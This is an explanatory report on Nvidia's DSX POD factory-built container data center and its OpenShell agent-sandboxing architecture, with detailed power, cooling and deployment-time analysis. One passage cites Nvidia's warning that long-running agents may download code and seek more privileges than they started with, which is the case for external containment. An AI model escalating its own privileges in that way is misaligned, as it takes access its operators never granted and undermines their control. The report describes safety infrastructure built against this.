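# Nvidia's DSX POD and OpenShell Reference Architecture, announced at GTC Berlin in October 2026

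## What Nvidia announced in Berlin and the terms needed to follow it

Nvidia announced two designs, DSX POD and the OpenShell Reference Architecture, in Berlin on 21 October 2026. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the American company's chips. DSX POD is an AI data center that manufacturers assemble in a factory and ship in containers. The OpenShell Reference Architecture combines software and chips to limit what AI agents can reach and do. AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools.

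Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented DSX POD and the OpenShell Reference Architecture in a keynote at the Tempodrom, a Berlin event hall, before about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). The speech was the main event of GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, which was scheduled for 20 to 22 October, according to ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*.

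DSX POD packs Nvidia's newest rack-sized computers into containers with the cables and cooling pipes already in place. A partner company builds and tests the containers, then delivers them to a site where the foundations, power and cooling connections are ready. Nvidia said this could cut deployment from six months to as little as two weeks, according to KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026).

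OpenShell is open-source software that runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and enforces written rules from outside the agent. The reference architecture combines OpenShell with the Nvidia processors it runs on and an optional layer of security hardware. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) calls this "full-stack, industrial-scale infrastructure". Part of this was public before Berlin. By 28 September, Nvidia had launched an Open Agent Safety Platform that also paired software containment with independent hardware monitoring (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*).

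Huang also urged Europe to build its own AI capacity. "You want to be producing the AI," he said, at the end of a tour through London, Paris, Stockholm and Dublin. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to ABC News, and Nvidia would supply much of the equipment if it tried to catch up. Greenpeace protesters briefly interrupted the speech, according to Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*.

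The other news included robots and telecom work with Nokia (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia's Berlin GTC*) and a laptop called RTX Spark (Tsai, 2026, *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction*).

### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links they need to run. Data centers built for AI are used for training and inference. During training, the computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when someone sends it a question and it computes a reply.

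Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the multiplications can run at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in any computer, has a modest number of powerful cores that handle varied instructions well. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which is the same sort of work, and AI researchers later adopted them. An AI data center still needs CPUs to prepare data, run ordinary software and keep the GPUs supplied with work.

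These chips sit on boards, the boards sit in flat metal trays, and the trays slide into a rack, a cabinet about as tall as a door. Operators plan data centers by the rack because each one needs floor space, a power feed and cooling.

An AI data center produces tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads or writes. A short English word is often one token and a longer word several. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and AI companies commonly charge their business customers by the million tokens. Tokens therefore measure a data center's output roughly as kilowatt-hours measure a power station's. Nvidia's term "AI factory", meaning a data center built to train and run AI models, is based on this comparison. In one technical post, Nvidia describes these factories as always-on plants that "continuously convert power, silicon, and data into intelligence".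 *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (Kerravala, 2026) quotes Huang as saying in Berlin that "AI is a manufacturing industry".

The comparison is imperfect because kilowatt-hours are all alike, whereas a token from a large model takes far more computing than one from a small model and is usually worth more. Any figure in tokens therefore depends on the model and the task. For example, in July 2026 Nvidia said its new rack produced roughly 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026). A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), written for Nvidia, gave a figure of up to 30 times for agents doing coding work, compared with the GB300, the later version of that previous generation. Comparing the rack with a newer system should have narrowed the gap, so the choice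 of workload is the most likely reason it widened.

### AI agents

The simplest chatbot takes a question, produces an answer and stops. An AI agent uses the same kind of model but runs it in a loop with tools. The model processes the task and generates a request, such as a database search. A program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text again and generates the next step, and the loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is done.

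Koparkar's example is an agent that researches a company for an investor. It queries financial databases, searches news and company filings, has a second agent compare the company with its competitors, and combines the results into a recommendation. Agent work uses about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data Koparkar cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

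Much of that comes from rereading. Suppose an agent works for 20 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the text. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000, although the final text is only 20,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Data centers avoid most of the repeated calculation by storing intermediate results in a key-value cache, but the GPUs need quick access to that cache. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes operations on the cache as a growing bottleneck, and Nvidia now has a separate storage rack for it.

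Agents link the two Berlin designs. They increase demand for tokens, and therefore for data centers. They also act on real systems, unlike chatbots that only return text. In the post that accompanied the OpenShell announcement, Nvidia (2026) warned that an agent working for hours may download code, build new tools and ask for more privileges than it started with, which compounds the risk over time. The model chooses each step based on the last, so nobody writes out the agent's path in advance. Nvidia therefore concludes that "an agent cannot govern itself" and that the limits must be built into the computing infrastructure around it.

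### The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

The computer inside a DSX POD is the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's 2026 rack-sized machine. It has 36 CPUs, called Vera, and 72 GPUs, called Rubin. NVL stands for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. Nvidia's product page lists the rack as in full production.

According to ASUS, one of the manufacturers that sell the rack, the processors sit in 18 compute trays. That works out to four GPUs and two CPUs per tray. Nine NVLink switches, which pass data among the GPUs, sit between the upper and lower groups of trays. The rack also has 144 network adapters for outside traffic and 18 BlueField-4 units, which are separate processors that handle network traffic and security.

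An ordinary rack holds independent servers, each with its own processors and memory and often its own jobs. They exchange data over a network that is slow compared with the connections inside each server. In the NVL72, NVLink switches let the GPUs exchange data fast enough to work as one machine. This is useful because the largest models do not fit in a single GPU's memory. An operator can split such a model across the rack, with each GPU holding a part and passing its results to the others many times for every token. To use more than 72 GPUs, operators connect racks through a more conventional network. Engineers call linking more GPUs within a rack "scaling up" and connecting more racks "scaling out".

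Packing so much into one cabinet produces heat that moving air cannot easily carry off. The Rubin generation has no fans. Liquid in a closed loop cools every chip and network component, and it can enter at up to 45°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) on Nvidia's blog.

The NVL72 also needs much more power than a rack of ordinary business servers, which typically draws about 5 to 15 kilowatts. ASUS fits it with four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each, for a total of 440 kilowatts. That is the shelves' capacity, not a measured draw, and manufacturers normally include spare capacity in case a shelf fails. But even half of that would be more than ten times what an ordinary rack needs.

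Such a machine needs a room with coolant pipes, heavy electrical equipment and a floor that can bear the weight. The network cables between racks also have to follow a plan. A customer therefore cannot simply install the machine in an existing server room, and the design of the rack partly determines the design of the building.

### From chips to whole data centers

In its post on DSX POD, Nvidia (2026) describes how it moved from chips and boards to complete racks, then to large reference architectures such as DGX SuperPOD. A reference architecture, or reference design, is a tested blueprint that other companies build from. It specifies which parts to use and how to connect them, so that each customer does not have to work that out independently.

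DGX SuperPOD is a blueprint for a large cluster of Nvidia computers. Nvidia says it scales to tens of thousands of GPUs and calls it a data center platform because it combines the computers with storage, networking and management software. DGX POD, an older and smaller Nvidia blueprint, already included guidance on power and cooling.

DSX is Nvidia's design framework for whole AI data centers. It covers computing, networking, storage, power, cooling, facility controls and the software that ties them together. It also lets engineers model a planned site in Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation software, and test the design before construction. Partners such as Siemens and Schneider Electric supply software for this. Nvidia says the framework can scale to sites of several gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

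DSX POD is a way of building a DSX design with factory-built containers. Nvidia still supports conventional construction and on-site assembly, which it calls "important options". DSX POD is easily confused with DGX POD and Vera Rubin POD. Tom's Hardware describes the Vera Rubin POD as a 40-rack supercomputer made up of five kinds of rack, including the NVL72. The Vera Rubin POD is a configuration of computers, while a DSX POD also includes the container around them, with its power and cooling equipment.

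Nvidia supplies the validated design but does not build the data centers. Partner companies manufacture the containers, adapt them to local conditions, install them and support them afterwards. *DSX Pod* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, reported that manufacturers and equipment makers had already signed up. Any deployment times and efficiency gains in Nvidia's announcement therefore describe the design, and a customer's results will depend on the partner that builds it and on the site.

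Kerravala thinks the Berlin announcements show Nvidia moving from selling AI's most important component to selling "the operating model for AI". That fairly describes Nvidia's ambition, but it is perhaps a little grand for the pod itself. A DSX POD is a container full of Nvidia racks, and making racks quicker to install also helps Nvidia sell them faster.

### Where Huang sees the constraints

According to Kerravala, Huang spent surprisingly little of the keynote on chips. Huang argued that the constraints on AI have shifted to how fast companies can deploy the hardware, how much power they can get, whether they can run AI securely, and whether they can use their own data. Nvidia had a product for each. DSX POD is meant to speed up deployment, the wider DSX framework includes software to manage power, and OpenShell addresses security. For company data, Nvidia announced an Agent Knowledge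 Foundation, an addition to its toolkit for building agents, and Kumo, a family of models for structured data, the kind stored in tables.

The argument about speed is based on how conventional projects run. Teams choose a site, design its power and cooling, lay out the hall, and install racks and cables. Only then can they test the network and the cluster, piece by piece, and bring the service online. Specialized workers are scarce, many steps must wait for earlier ones, and the expensive hardware earns nothing in the meantime. In the statement that Patrizio quotes, Huang said that "an AI factory creates value when it starts producing tokens," rather than when construction ends.

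Nvidia had said most of this before October. An earlier Nvidia article on the Rubin chips, which the technology reseller WWT republished as *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, named power, reliability, security and speed of deployment as the constraints that now define scale. Hsiao likewise read Nvidia's July figures as a pitch that electricity, not silicon, is the scarce resource. This consistency suggests that Huang was not improvising a theme for a European audience. It is weaker evidence that the theme is right, because these accounts all start from Nvidia, which sells a remedy for every constraint on the list.

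Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of the investment firm General Catalyst, told reporters before the speech that "the big bottleneck is compute", meaning computing power. Her comment is consistent with Huang's view but doesn't confirm it, because developers face the same shortage whether the missing piece is a GPU, a finished building or a grid connection. The difference matters much more to builders, since factory assembly makes putting racks together faster, but the containers still need a site with electricity, which the design does not supply.

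## What a DSX POD contains

Each DSX POD holds seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, Kerravala reports, which gives it 504 GPUs (7 × 72) and 252 Vera CPUs (7 × 36). *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from the server maker GIGABYTE, lists 165.6 terabytes of fast GPU memory for eight racks, so a pod's seven racks have about 145 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a pod could run many copies and still have room for agents' key-value caches.

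The 40-rack Vera Rubin POD is much larger. Nvidia says it has 1,152 Rubin GPUs, which fill 16 NVL72 racks. The remaining 24 racks handle storage and other jobs.

### Copper, network and storage

Each rack receives data over the network, which can be users' requests, training text, or the parameters of a model that is starting up. The GPUs exchange intermediate results through NVLink, and the rack sends out tokens or, during training, updated parameters. According to Kerravala, a pod contains roughly 20 kilometers of NVLink copper, or nearly 3 kilometers per rack. Nvidia's earlier NVL72 had about 5,000 NVLink copper cables. If the new rack has a similar number, the average cable is under 60 centimeters long.

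The cables are short because copper carries signals this fast for only a meter or two. Within that distance, copper costs less and uses less power than optical fiber, which needs a device at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. The design standardizes this part of the cabling by using the complete NVL72, which has a fixed cable layout. This saves less installation work than the 20-kilometer figure suggests, because manufacturers already ship NVL72 racks with the NVLink cabling installed, so crews at a conventional data center don't have to install it either.

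Kerravala puts the network between racks at about 17 kilometers of cabling per pod, which crews at a conventional site would have to install. With 144 network adapters per rack, a pod has 1,008, so the cabling averages about 17 meters per adapter, including the links between switches. The switches read the address on each packet of data and forward it to another rack, to storage or out of the container. A standard layout fixes which adapter connects to which switch and where each cable runs, so technicians don't have to plan a thousand connections again for every customer.

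Storage holds training data, finished models and checkpoints, and supplies them to the racks over this network. Checkpoints are saved copies of a partly trained model that let a job restart after a fault. Nvidia includes storage among the parts whose requirements the design coordinates, but all seven racks are computing racks, so a large shared store needs separate equipment. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a guide to conventional campuses, places high-speed storage beside the central network equipment and away from the GPU racks. A site with many pods would probably need something similar, because every pod working on one training job has to reach the same data.

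### Power and cooling

Electricity enters the container as 800-volt direct current through a standardized connection, according to an Nvidia representative cited in ServerNews' Russian trade report *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). The grid supplies alternating current, usually at a much higher voltage, so the site still needs transformers and rectifiers to convert it. Inside the container, converters lower the voltage to about 50 volts for the busbar, a thick metal conductor that runs up the back of each rack. Converters on the boards then lower it to around one volt for the chips.

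The high input voltage keeps the current manageable. Current is power divided by voltage, so a rack drawing 330 kilowatts needs about 410 amps at 800 volts and 6,600 amps at 50 volts. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so sending the same power through the same conductor would waste 256 times as much energy at 50 volts as at 800. Engineers therefore keep the low-voltage stretch as short as they can. The busbar still gets hot enough that Nvidia cools it with liquid. Nvidia also gave the rack 20 times more energy storage to keep its power steady, because thousands of GPUs working on one job tend to start and pause together.

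Nearly all of this electricity leaves the container as heat. Coolant enters the racks at up to 45°C and flows through metal plates on the chips. For its campuses, Nvidia specifies a flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt. At that rate, a 330-kilowatt rack needs 495 liters a minute and seven racks need about 3,465. If the coolant is mostly water, it leaves roughly 10°C warmer, at up to about 55°C.

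A coolant distribution unit, which is a set of pumps and a heat exchanger, then transfers the heat to the building's water loop, which carries it to coolers outdoors. The two liquids do not mix, so dirt from the building's pipes stays out of the narrow channels above the chips.

In a DSX POD, the partner fits the pipework at the factory, and the design specifies where the pipes connect to the site. Nvidia has also begun to standardize the surrounding equipment. Its DSX Ready program sets technical requirements for battery storage and liquid cooling systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*.

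### Sensors and management software

A coolant leak beside two megawatts of electrical equipment can destroy a lot of hardware, so operators need to find it quickly. M Computers' slides on Nvidia's previous generation, *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), show leak detectors, valves that control coolant flow to racks, meters on the power conductors and sensors for the surrounding air. These devices send readings to a local controller, and a messaging system passes the data between the building's controls and the software that runs the cluster, in a structure Nvidia defined. DSX POD probably uses a similar arrangement.

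Building controls can detect that a rack's coolant flow is falling, but they don't have data on which jobs are running there. The cluster software tracks the jobs, and the link gives it the coolant reading, so it can move the work elsewhere and shut the rack down before the chips overheat.

Nvidia sells or shares much of this software under the name DSX OS. Its components handle updates, keep different customers' work separate, and automate health checks and fault recovery. Identical containers should make such software easier to maintain, because a sensor reading means the same thing at every site.

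### How many pods fit into 100 megawatts

Nvidia's campus guide lists the thermal design power of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as 330 kilowatts. This is the heat that a cooling system must be able to remove. It also indicates how much power the rack needs, since nearly all the electricity becomes heat. Seven racks total 2.31 megawatts.

GIGABYTE gives a lower figure of up to 240 kilowatts per rack, or 1.68 megawatts for seven racks. The difference may come from safety margins. Any three of the four power shelves in ASUS's version supply exactly 330 kilowatts, so Nvidia's figure looks like the most a rack could draw with one shelf out of service. GIGABYTE's may be closer to the most a rack draws in normal use.

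A site also needs power for everything around the racks. The estimates below add 20%, half for network switches and storage and half for pumps, outdoor coolers and losses in power conversion. The networking and storage allowance is close to the proportion in Nvidia's example campus, where Nvidia allots 22.8 megawatts to the network core and shared services and 240 megawatts to the computing halls. The allowance for cooling and losses is an assumption, reasonable for warm-liquid cooling in a mild climate but probably too low for a hot one.

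| Source of rack power | Power per rack | Seven racks | With 20% overhead | Pods in 100 MW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 330 kW | 2.31 MW | 2.77 MW | 36 | 18,144 |
| GIGABYTE | 240 kW | 1.68 MW | 2.02 MW | 49 | 24,696 |

Without overhead, the results would be 43 and 59 pods. A cautious planner would use 36 because the grid connection has to cover peak power draw, but an operator who caps the racks' power could fit more.

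Nvidia's example campus is a poor guide here because its 240 megawatts, divided among 1,536 GPU racks, come to only about 156 kilowatts per rack, including cooling. The example must be based on either a less powerful rack or a power limit.

### Fitting the racks into a container

The racks in a pod travel already connected to each other and to the container's pipes, whereas an ordinary rack travels to a data center once, in packaging, and then stands on a solid floor. Nvidia says the pod's racks must meet their mechanical, electrical, thermal and network specifications during assembly, transport, installation and operation.

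Weight is the most obvious problem, but perhaps not the worst. The previous NVL72 weighed about 1.36 tonnes and stood on about 0.65 square meters of floor, a load of roughly 2 tonnes per square meter. Seven such racks weigh about 9.5 tonnes. A standard 40-foot shipping container can carry more than 25 tonnes, so the total is manageable if a pod is about that size. But the load is concentrated in one row, so the floor has to spread it into the container's frame, including while a crane lifts the pod by its corners.

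Road and sea transport then shake that weight for days. Racks already have to withstand large forces between their components and frame. In an earlier version, Nvidia added more than 100 pounds of steel to handle 6,000 pounds of this force (about the weight of 2.7 tonnes). Trays in these racks plug in through blind-mate connectors, which line up by themselves as a technician slides the tray in, but work only while the parts stay closely aligned. A jolt that shifts a tray slightly might cause a coolant leak, or occasional data errors on one of several thousand cables, which are much harder to trace. A pod that passed every factory test could therefore still arrive with faults.

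Coolant connections have a similar weakness where the container meets the site. Pipes expand as they warm, and a container that settles unevenly on its foundation pulls on the joints. Flexible hoses can absorb some of this movement. Factory assembly helps with the joints inside the container, because workers can pressure-test them in good conditions and leave only a few large connections to make on site.

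Removing the heat with air alone would be impractical. To remove 2.31 megawatts with air that warmed by 15°C, fans would need to move about 130 cubic meters a second, well over the volume of a 40-foot container. Water can remove the same heat at about 58 liters a second. Nvidia's previous generation used both air and water, according to Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, so a container for those racks would also have needed large air handlers. The fanless Rubin racks avoid this, although some equipment around them may still need air cooling, as it does on Nvidia's campuses.

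Operators have little time to react when liquid cooling fails. In Nvidia's campus design, the cooling plant for the GPUs has no battery backup, so during a power cut the water already in the pipes absorbs heat until the generators start. A handful of containers with short pipes would hold much less water, so their operators might need a storage tank or battery-powered pumps.

Repairs may be the task least suited to a container. An NVL72 rack is about 1.1 meters deep, and a standard container is about 2.35 meters wide inside. A row of racks along its length leaves about 1.25 meters in total, front and back, and a technician needs most of that to pull out a tray. A manufacturer can build a wider container or put doors in the outer wall, but open doors let in rain and dust.

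Two features of the Rubin racks should make maintenance easier. Their trays have no internal cables, which Nvidia says makes servicing three times faster, and the hardware monitors its own health, so an operator can plan some repairs in advance. An operator could also leave failed trays switched off and fix several in one visit, though the GPUs in those trays would sit idle until then. For its previous generation, Nvidia recommended data centers where staff can maintain any part without stopping the rest. Meeting that standard in a container requires fitting spare pumps and power equipment into an already tight space.

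### Joining containers into a cluster

An operator expands a site by adding another container and connecting its power, coolant and network. NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack, so racks communicate over the slower network, whether they are in the same pod or different ones. By Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second over NVLink but only about 0.2 through its network adapters. Engineers therefore keep the parts of a model that communicate most within one rack. Other racks run separate copies of the model or handle a different stage of the calculation.

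Fiber links the containers to a central group of switches. On its campuses, Nvidia limits these links to 500 meters. It puts the switches in the middle of the site and, where the fiber would still be too long, arranges the building in an H shape.

Distance is unlikely to be a problem for 100 megawatts of pods. If each of the 36 containers took up 200 square meters, including access lanes, they would cover a square about 85 meters on a side. Transformers and outdoor coolers also need land, but there is plenty of margin.

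The number of connections is harder to deal with, because 36 pods have more than 36,000 network adapters and the central switches must handle traffic between all of them. Nvidia's campus network comes in fixed sizes, measured in units of 16 racks in the example campus. Thirty-six pods contain 252 racks, which would nearly fill the 16-unit size. A 37th pod would exceed that size, and for in-between cases Nvidia advises installing the next size up, which has 21 units. Even with factory assembly, crews still have to build and test the central network on site.

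Kerravala thinks pods suit sites of hundreds of megawatts, and that gigawatt campuses will keep using conventional buildings because they benefit from economies of scale. A gigawatt campus would need about 360 containers of 2.77 megawatts each, every one with its own walls, doors, pipe connections and safety systems, whereas equipment in a few large halls could share them.

### Earlier modular data centers and current rivals

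Nvidia acknowledges in its post that "modular and prefabricated data centers already exist." Sun Microsystems presented one in a 20-foot shipping container in 2006. Google disclosed in 2009 that it had been running a data center made of containers since 2005, each holding 1,160 servers and using up to 250 kilowatts. A single NVL72 rack can need more power than one of those containers. Microsoft also filled part of a Chicago data center with containers, but the big cloud companies mostly went back to open halls for their largest sites.

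Containers remained useful where a building is hard to put up. Microsoft introduced its Azure Modular Datacenter in 2020 for remote and harsh locations, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered a modular data center to the US military in 2023. In *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories*, Chang (2026) finds that these products are prefabricated like DSX POD but differ from it in computing design, power needs and market. The Microsoft and AWS products are meant for the edge, meaning small installations close to where people collect or use the data.

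DSX POD's closest competitors are products from Nvidia's own partners. HPE, for example, already sold a liquid-cooled AI container with up to 1.5 megawatts per module. ServerNews lists HPE among the 17 companies working with Nvidia on DSX POD, along with Dell, Lenovo, Schneider Electric and Vertiv. The data center developer DayOne (2026) announced a day after the Berlin keynote that its modular platforms support the design. Tu (2026) reports in *Nvidia DSX POD leads modular wave* that Taiwanese manufacturers are also moving into the business. The speed with which so many companies signed up suggests that much of the engineering already existed.

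Nvidia has also promised quick deployment before. It described an early DGX SuperPOD, built from 64 of its DGX-2 computers, as a system that "deploys in weeks". That blueprint was for equipment in a data center hall, whereas a DSX POD comes with its own enclosure.

The main new element is the shared specification. Manufacturers previously had to work out for themselves how to fit Nvidia's racks into a container, but Nvidia now specifies the container as well as designing the racks. This should reduce duplicated effort and make it easier for customers to compare suppliers.

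It also helps Nvidia against its competitors. AMD, Amazon and Google all have their own rack-sized AI systems, as the research firm SemiAnalysis points out, but a customer with containers designed around the NVL72 cannot easily switch to them. Nvidia plans to contribute the rack and tray designs to an industry consortium as an open standard, which would help other companies make compatible parts but wouldn't make an AMD rack fit the container's cabling and pipes.

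It is less clear who will buy the pods. Nvidia says it designed them for organizations that want to bring hundreds of megawatts online quickly. Analysts at the market research firm IDC, cited by ServerNews, see three smaller uses: sovereign projects that need physically isolated hardware, specialized AI projects of modest size, and edge sites. These uses fit the size of a single pod better, and serving them would put Nvidia in more direct competition with Microsoft and AWS. The partners don't plan to start deliveries until early 2027, so there are no installations yet to show who the buyers are.

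Buyers also have to consider how long a container will stay useful. In 2025 Nvidia announced Kyber, a later rack design that would draw up to 600 kilowatts. Seven Kyber racks would need up to 4.2 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the racks in the current pod. An owner who wanted to upgrade would probably have to replace the power and cooling equipment too, so a new container might be simpler.

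## How a DSX POD is built, delivered and started

Builders of a conventional AI data center mostly have to work in a fixed order. The owner chooses a site with enough land, electricity and network capacity. Engineers then design the power and cooling for a particular kind of rack, because pumps and transformers sized for 240 kilowatts per rack may be too small for 330. Next they lay out the hall, which they have to do before ordering network cables because each rack's position determines how long its cables must be.

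When the racks arrive, crews fix them in place, flush the pipes to remove grit, and connect the racks to power and coolant. Other crews run cables between the racks and clean the end of every optical fiber, because a speck of dust there can block some of the light.

Technicians then test single connections, whole racks, and finally groups of racks working on one calculation. The GPUs in a training job exchange results constantly and wait for the slowest one, so a single bad connection can slow down thousands of processors. A 100-megawatt site with 252 NVL72 racks has 36,288 network adapters. If 1% of them failed the first check and each took an hour to fix, the repairs would take one technician 363 hours, or about nine working weeks. Operators usually start in stages, using the racks that have passed while crews finish the rest.

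Late pumps delay the racks, which delays the network tests. Adding workers helps only up to a point, because most of them can't start until others have finished.

### What moves to the factory

With DSX POD, a partner company builds the containers while other crews prepare the site that will receive them. According to *NVIDIA verpackt komplette KI-Rechenzentren in Container* (2026), a report from the German hardware website TweakPC, the two jobs can run at the same time because container construction is separate from site preparation.

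The table shows the likely sequence. Partners may arrange the factory steps differently.

| Stage | At the partner's factory | At the customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Engineers adapt Nvidia's design to the project and order parts | The owner secures land, permits and a power connection |
| 2. Construction, in parallel | Workers install racks, pipes, power equipment and cables in the container | Crews build foundations, power supply, outdoor cooling and network links |
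| 3. Testing, in parallel | Technicians test the complete container | Crews test the power supply and flush the cooling pipes |
| 4. Delivery | The partner prepares and ships the container | Crews lift it onto its foundation |
| 5. Startup, with a target of two weeks | Factory engineers may help remotely | Crews connect the container, repeat key tests and start the service |

Rack installation, most of the cabling and much of the testing move from the site to the factory. Most of the heavy electrical work still happens on site. The design fixes the positions of the racks inside the container, but someone still has to choose the site and arrange the containers on it.

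Besides running in parallel, factory work lets the same workers build the same container repeatedly, so they get faster and make fewer mistakes. Crews at a conventional site may never build the same hall twice. If factory workers find a badly routed cable in the third container, they can correct the fourth before it leaves. Rain doesn't stop the work, and specialists can stay in one place instead of traveling from project to project.

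Nvidia wants partners to test the integrated unit before they ship it. The tests should at least include checking the pipes for leaks, starting every processor and running traffic over the network. Manufacturers also commonly run new computers at high load for hours or days, because weak parts often fail early. Those failures are easier to fix in the factory, where there are spare parts and people who know the machine.

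Some faults can't show up in the factory, where a container isn't connected to the customer's central switches and draws power from the factory's supply. A job spread over 20 containers can't be tested until all 20 are in place. Technicians also have to repeat some of the factory tests on site, in case a connector shifted during the journey. The more they repeat, the less time the factory work saves on site, but a quick second test could leave faults for the customer to find.

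### The 14-day claim

Nvidia says deployment at a prepared site falls from about six months to as little as 14 days. In the press statement that Patrizio quotes, Huang was less specific, saying "months to weeks". Fourteen days is the low end, so even if the figure is accurate, a typical pod could take longer.

The figure is also still a target. Partners plan to deliver the first pods in early 2027, so as of December 2026 no customer has had a pod to test it on.

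ServerNews and TweakPC both report the figure without saying exactly when the two weeks begin and end. They most naturally begin when the container arrives. They cannot begin with the order, because two weeks would hardly be enough to build and ship seven racks in a container. The end is harder to guess. It could be when the racks switch on, when they pass their tests, or when the first paying customer's job runs, and those dates could easily be weeks apart. By Huang's own standard, that a factory creates value when it produces tokens, the period should last until the pod does useful work.

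The 14-day figure assumes a prepared site, according to both EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026) and Kerravala. Nvidia's post lists foundations, power and external network connections as work for the site teams. The equipment that produces the 800-volt supply must already be working, and the outdoor coolers and their pipes must be ready. The central network must also be ready if the pod will join a larger cluster. An owner who has all this has already finished a large part of a data center, and the wait for a grid connection or a permit may have taken longer than everything else.

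Neither ServerNews nor TweakPC gives a source for the six months other than Nvidia. Building a large data center from bare ground usually takes well over a year, so the six-month baseline probably covers installing, cabling and testing equipment in a finished hall. That would make the comparison reasonably fair, since both sides would start from a site with power and cooling. But a conventional project can take much less than six months. In October 2024 Nvidia said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started training at its Memphis site 19 days after the first rack arrived, and that the whole facility had taken 122 days. xAI used an existing factory building, spent heavily on speed and probably hadn't installed every rack by day 19, so this isn't a normal project, but it shows that good preparation and enough workers can save much of the same time without containers.

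The pod's effect on the length of a whole project depends on how long it takes to prepare the site (S months) and to build and ship the pod (F months). A conventional project takes S + 6 months if the racks are available when the hall is ready. A pod project takes half a month plus the longer of S and F.

| Site preparation (S) | Pod manufacture and shipping (F) | Conventional total | Pod total | Saving |
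|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already complete | 4 months | 6 months | 4.5 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 18 months | 12.5 months | 31% |
| 24 months | 4 months | 30 months | 24.5 months | 18% |

The four months for F are an assumption. Whenever the site takes longer than the pod, the saving is 5.5 months. This is useful, but it is a much smaller share of the total time than the 92% suggested by comparing six months with two weeks. The calculation may slightly understate DSX POD's saving, because a site for containers needs no hall and might be ready sooner. That advantage would not apply to an owner who already has a suitable hall.

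It is also unclear how many pods the 14 days cover. At Nvidia's power figure, a 100-megawatt site needs 36 pods. If each pod took a crew two weeks, one crew would need 504 days and six crews would need 12 weeks. A 300-megawatt site with 108 pods would take six crews 36 weeks, longer than Nvidia's six-month baseline. Crews would probably overlap the work, for example by connecting one container while testing another, and they should get faster with practice. Still, the two-week figure makes most sense for one pod or a small group.

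The first pods can serve users while crews install the others, because a model that answers questions can run within a single rack. A large training job has to wait until more of the site is ready, so a staged start benefits inference more than training.

The claim can't be tested properly unless a customer publishes the dates on which a pod arrived, was switched on, passed its tests and ran its first paid job. The same dates for a conventional installation of the same racks would be a better baseline than the round figure of six months.

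### Who builds, installs and supports it

Nvidia supplies only the design, so a customer buys the pod from a partner, which also installs and maintains it. Pods from different partners may therefore differ.

ServerNews names seven of the 17 partners. Bull, Dell, HPE and Lenovo make servers and larger computer systems. Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv make power equipment, and Schneider Electric and Vertiv also have large cooling businesses. A pod needs both kinds of expertise, so some of these companies will probably work together on a single container.

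Adapting the design to a region takes engineering work. Europe's grids run at 50 hertz and North America's at 60, but the 800-volt input should keep this difference outside the container, because the site's equipment converts the supply to direct current first. Other differences affect the container itself. The European Union's safety rules for low-voltage equipment cover direct current up to 1,500 volts, so they apply to an 800-volt system. Fire codes and noise limits vary between countries, and a site in northern Sweden needs more protection against freezing than one in Spain. The benefits of factory production depend on the containers being alike, so a sensible partner would make as many of the changes as possible in the equipment outside.

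Patrizio writes that Nvidia is positioning DSX POD as a "turnkey solution", meaning one that the customer only has to switch on. Whether it is one depends on the contract. If a coolant leak damages a rack, the cause might lie in the rack, the container's pipes or the site's pumps, which may come from three different companies. A customer is better off with one partner that accepts responsibility for all of them. The customer would also normally have to pursue that partner, not Nvidia, if startup took two months instead of 14 days, so it would make sense for the contract to include the 14-day deadline and define "started". A partner's willingness to accept penalties for missing the deadline would be good evidence of its confidence in the figure.

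Nvidia designed the pod for use anywhere in the world but announced it in Berlin because it considers quickly built modular capacity important for Europe. ServerNews's launch report names suppliers but no first customer. DayOne's announced support is a statement of compatibility, not an order.

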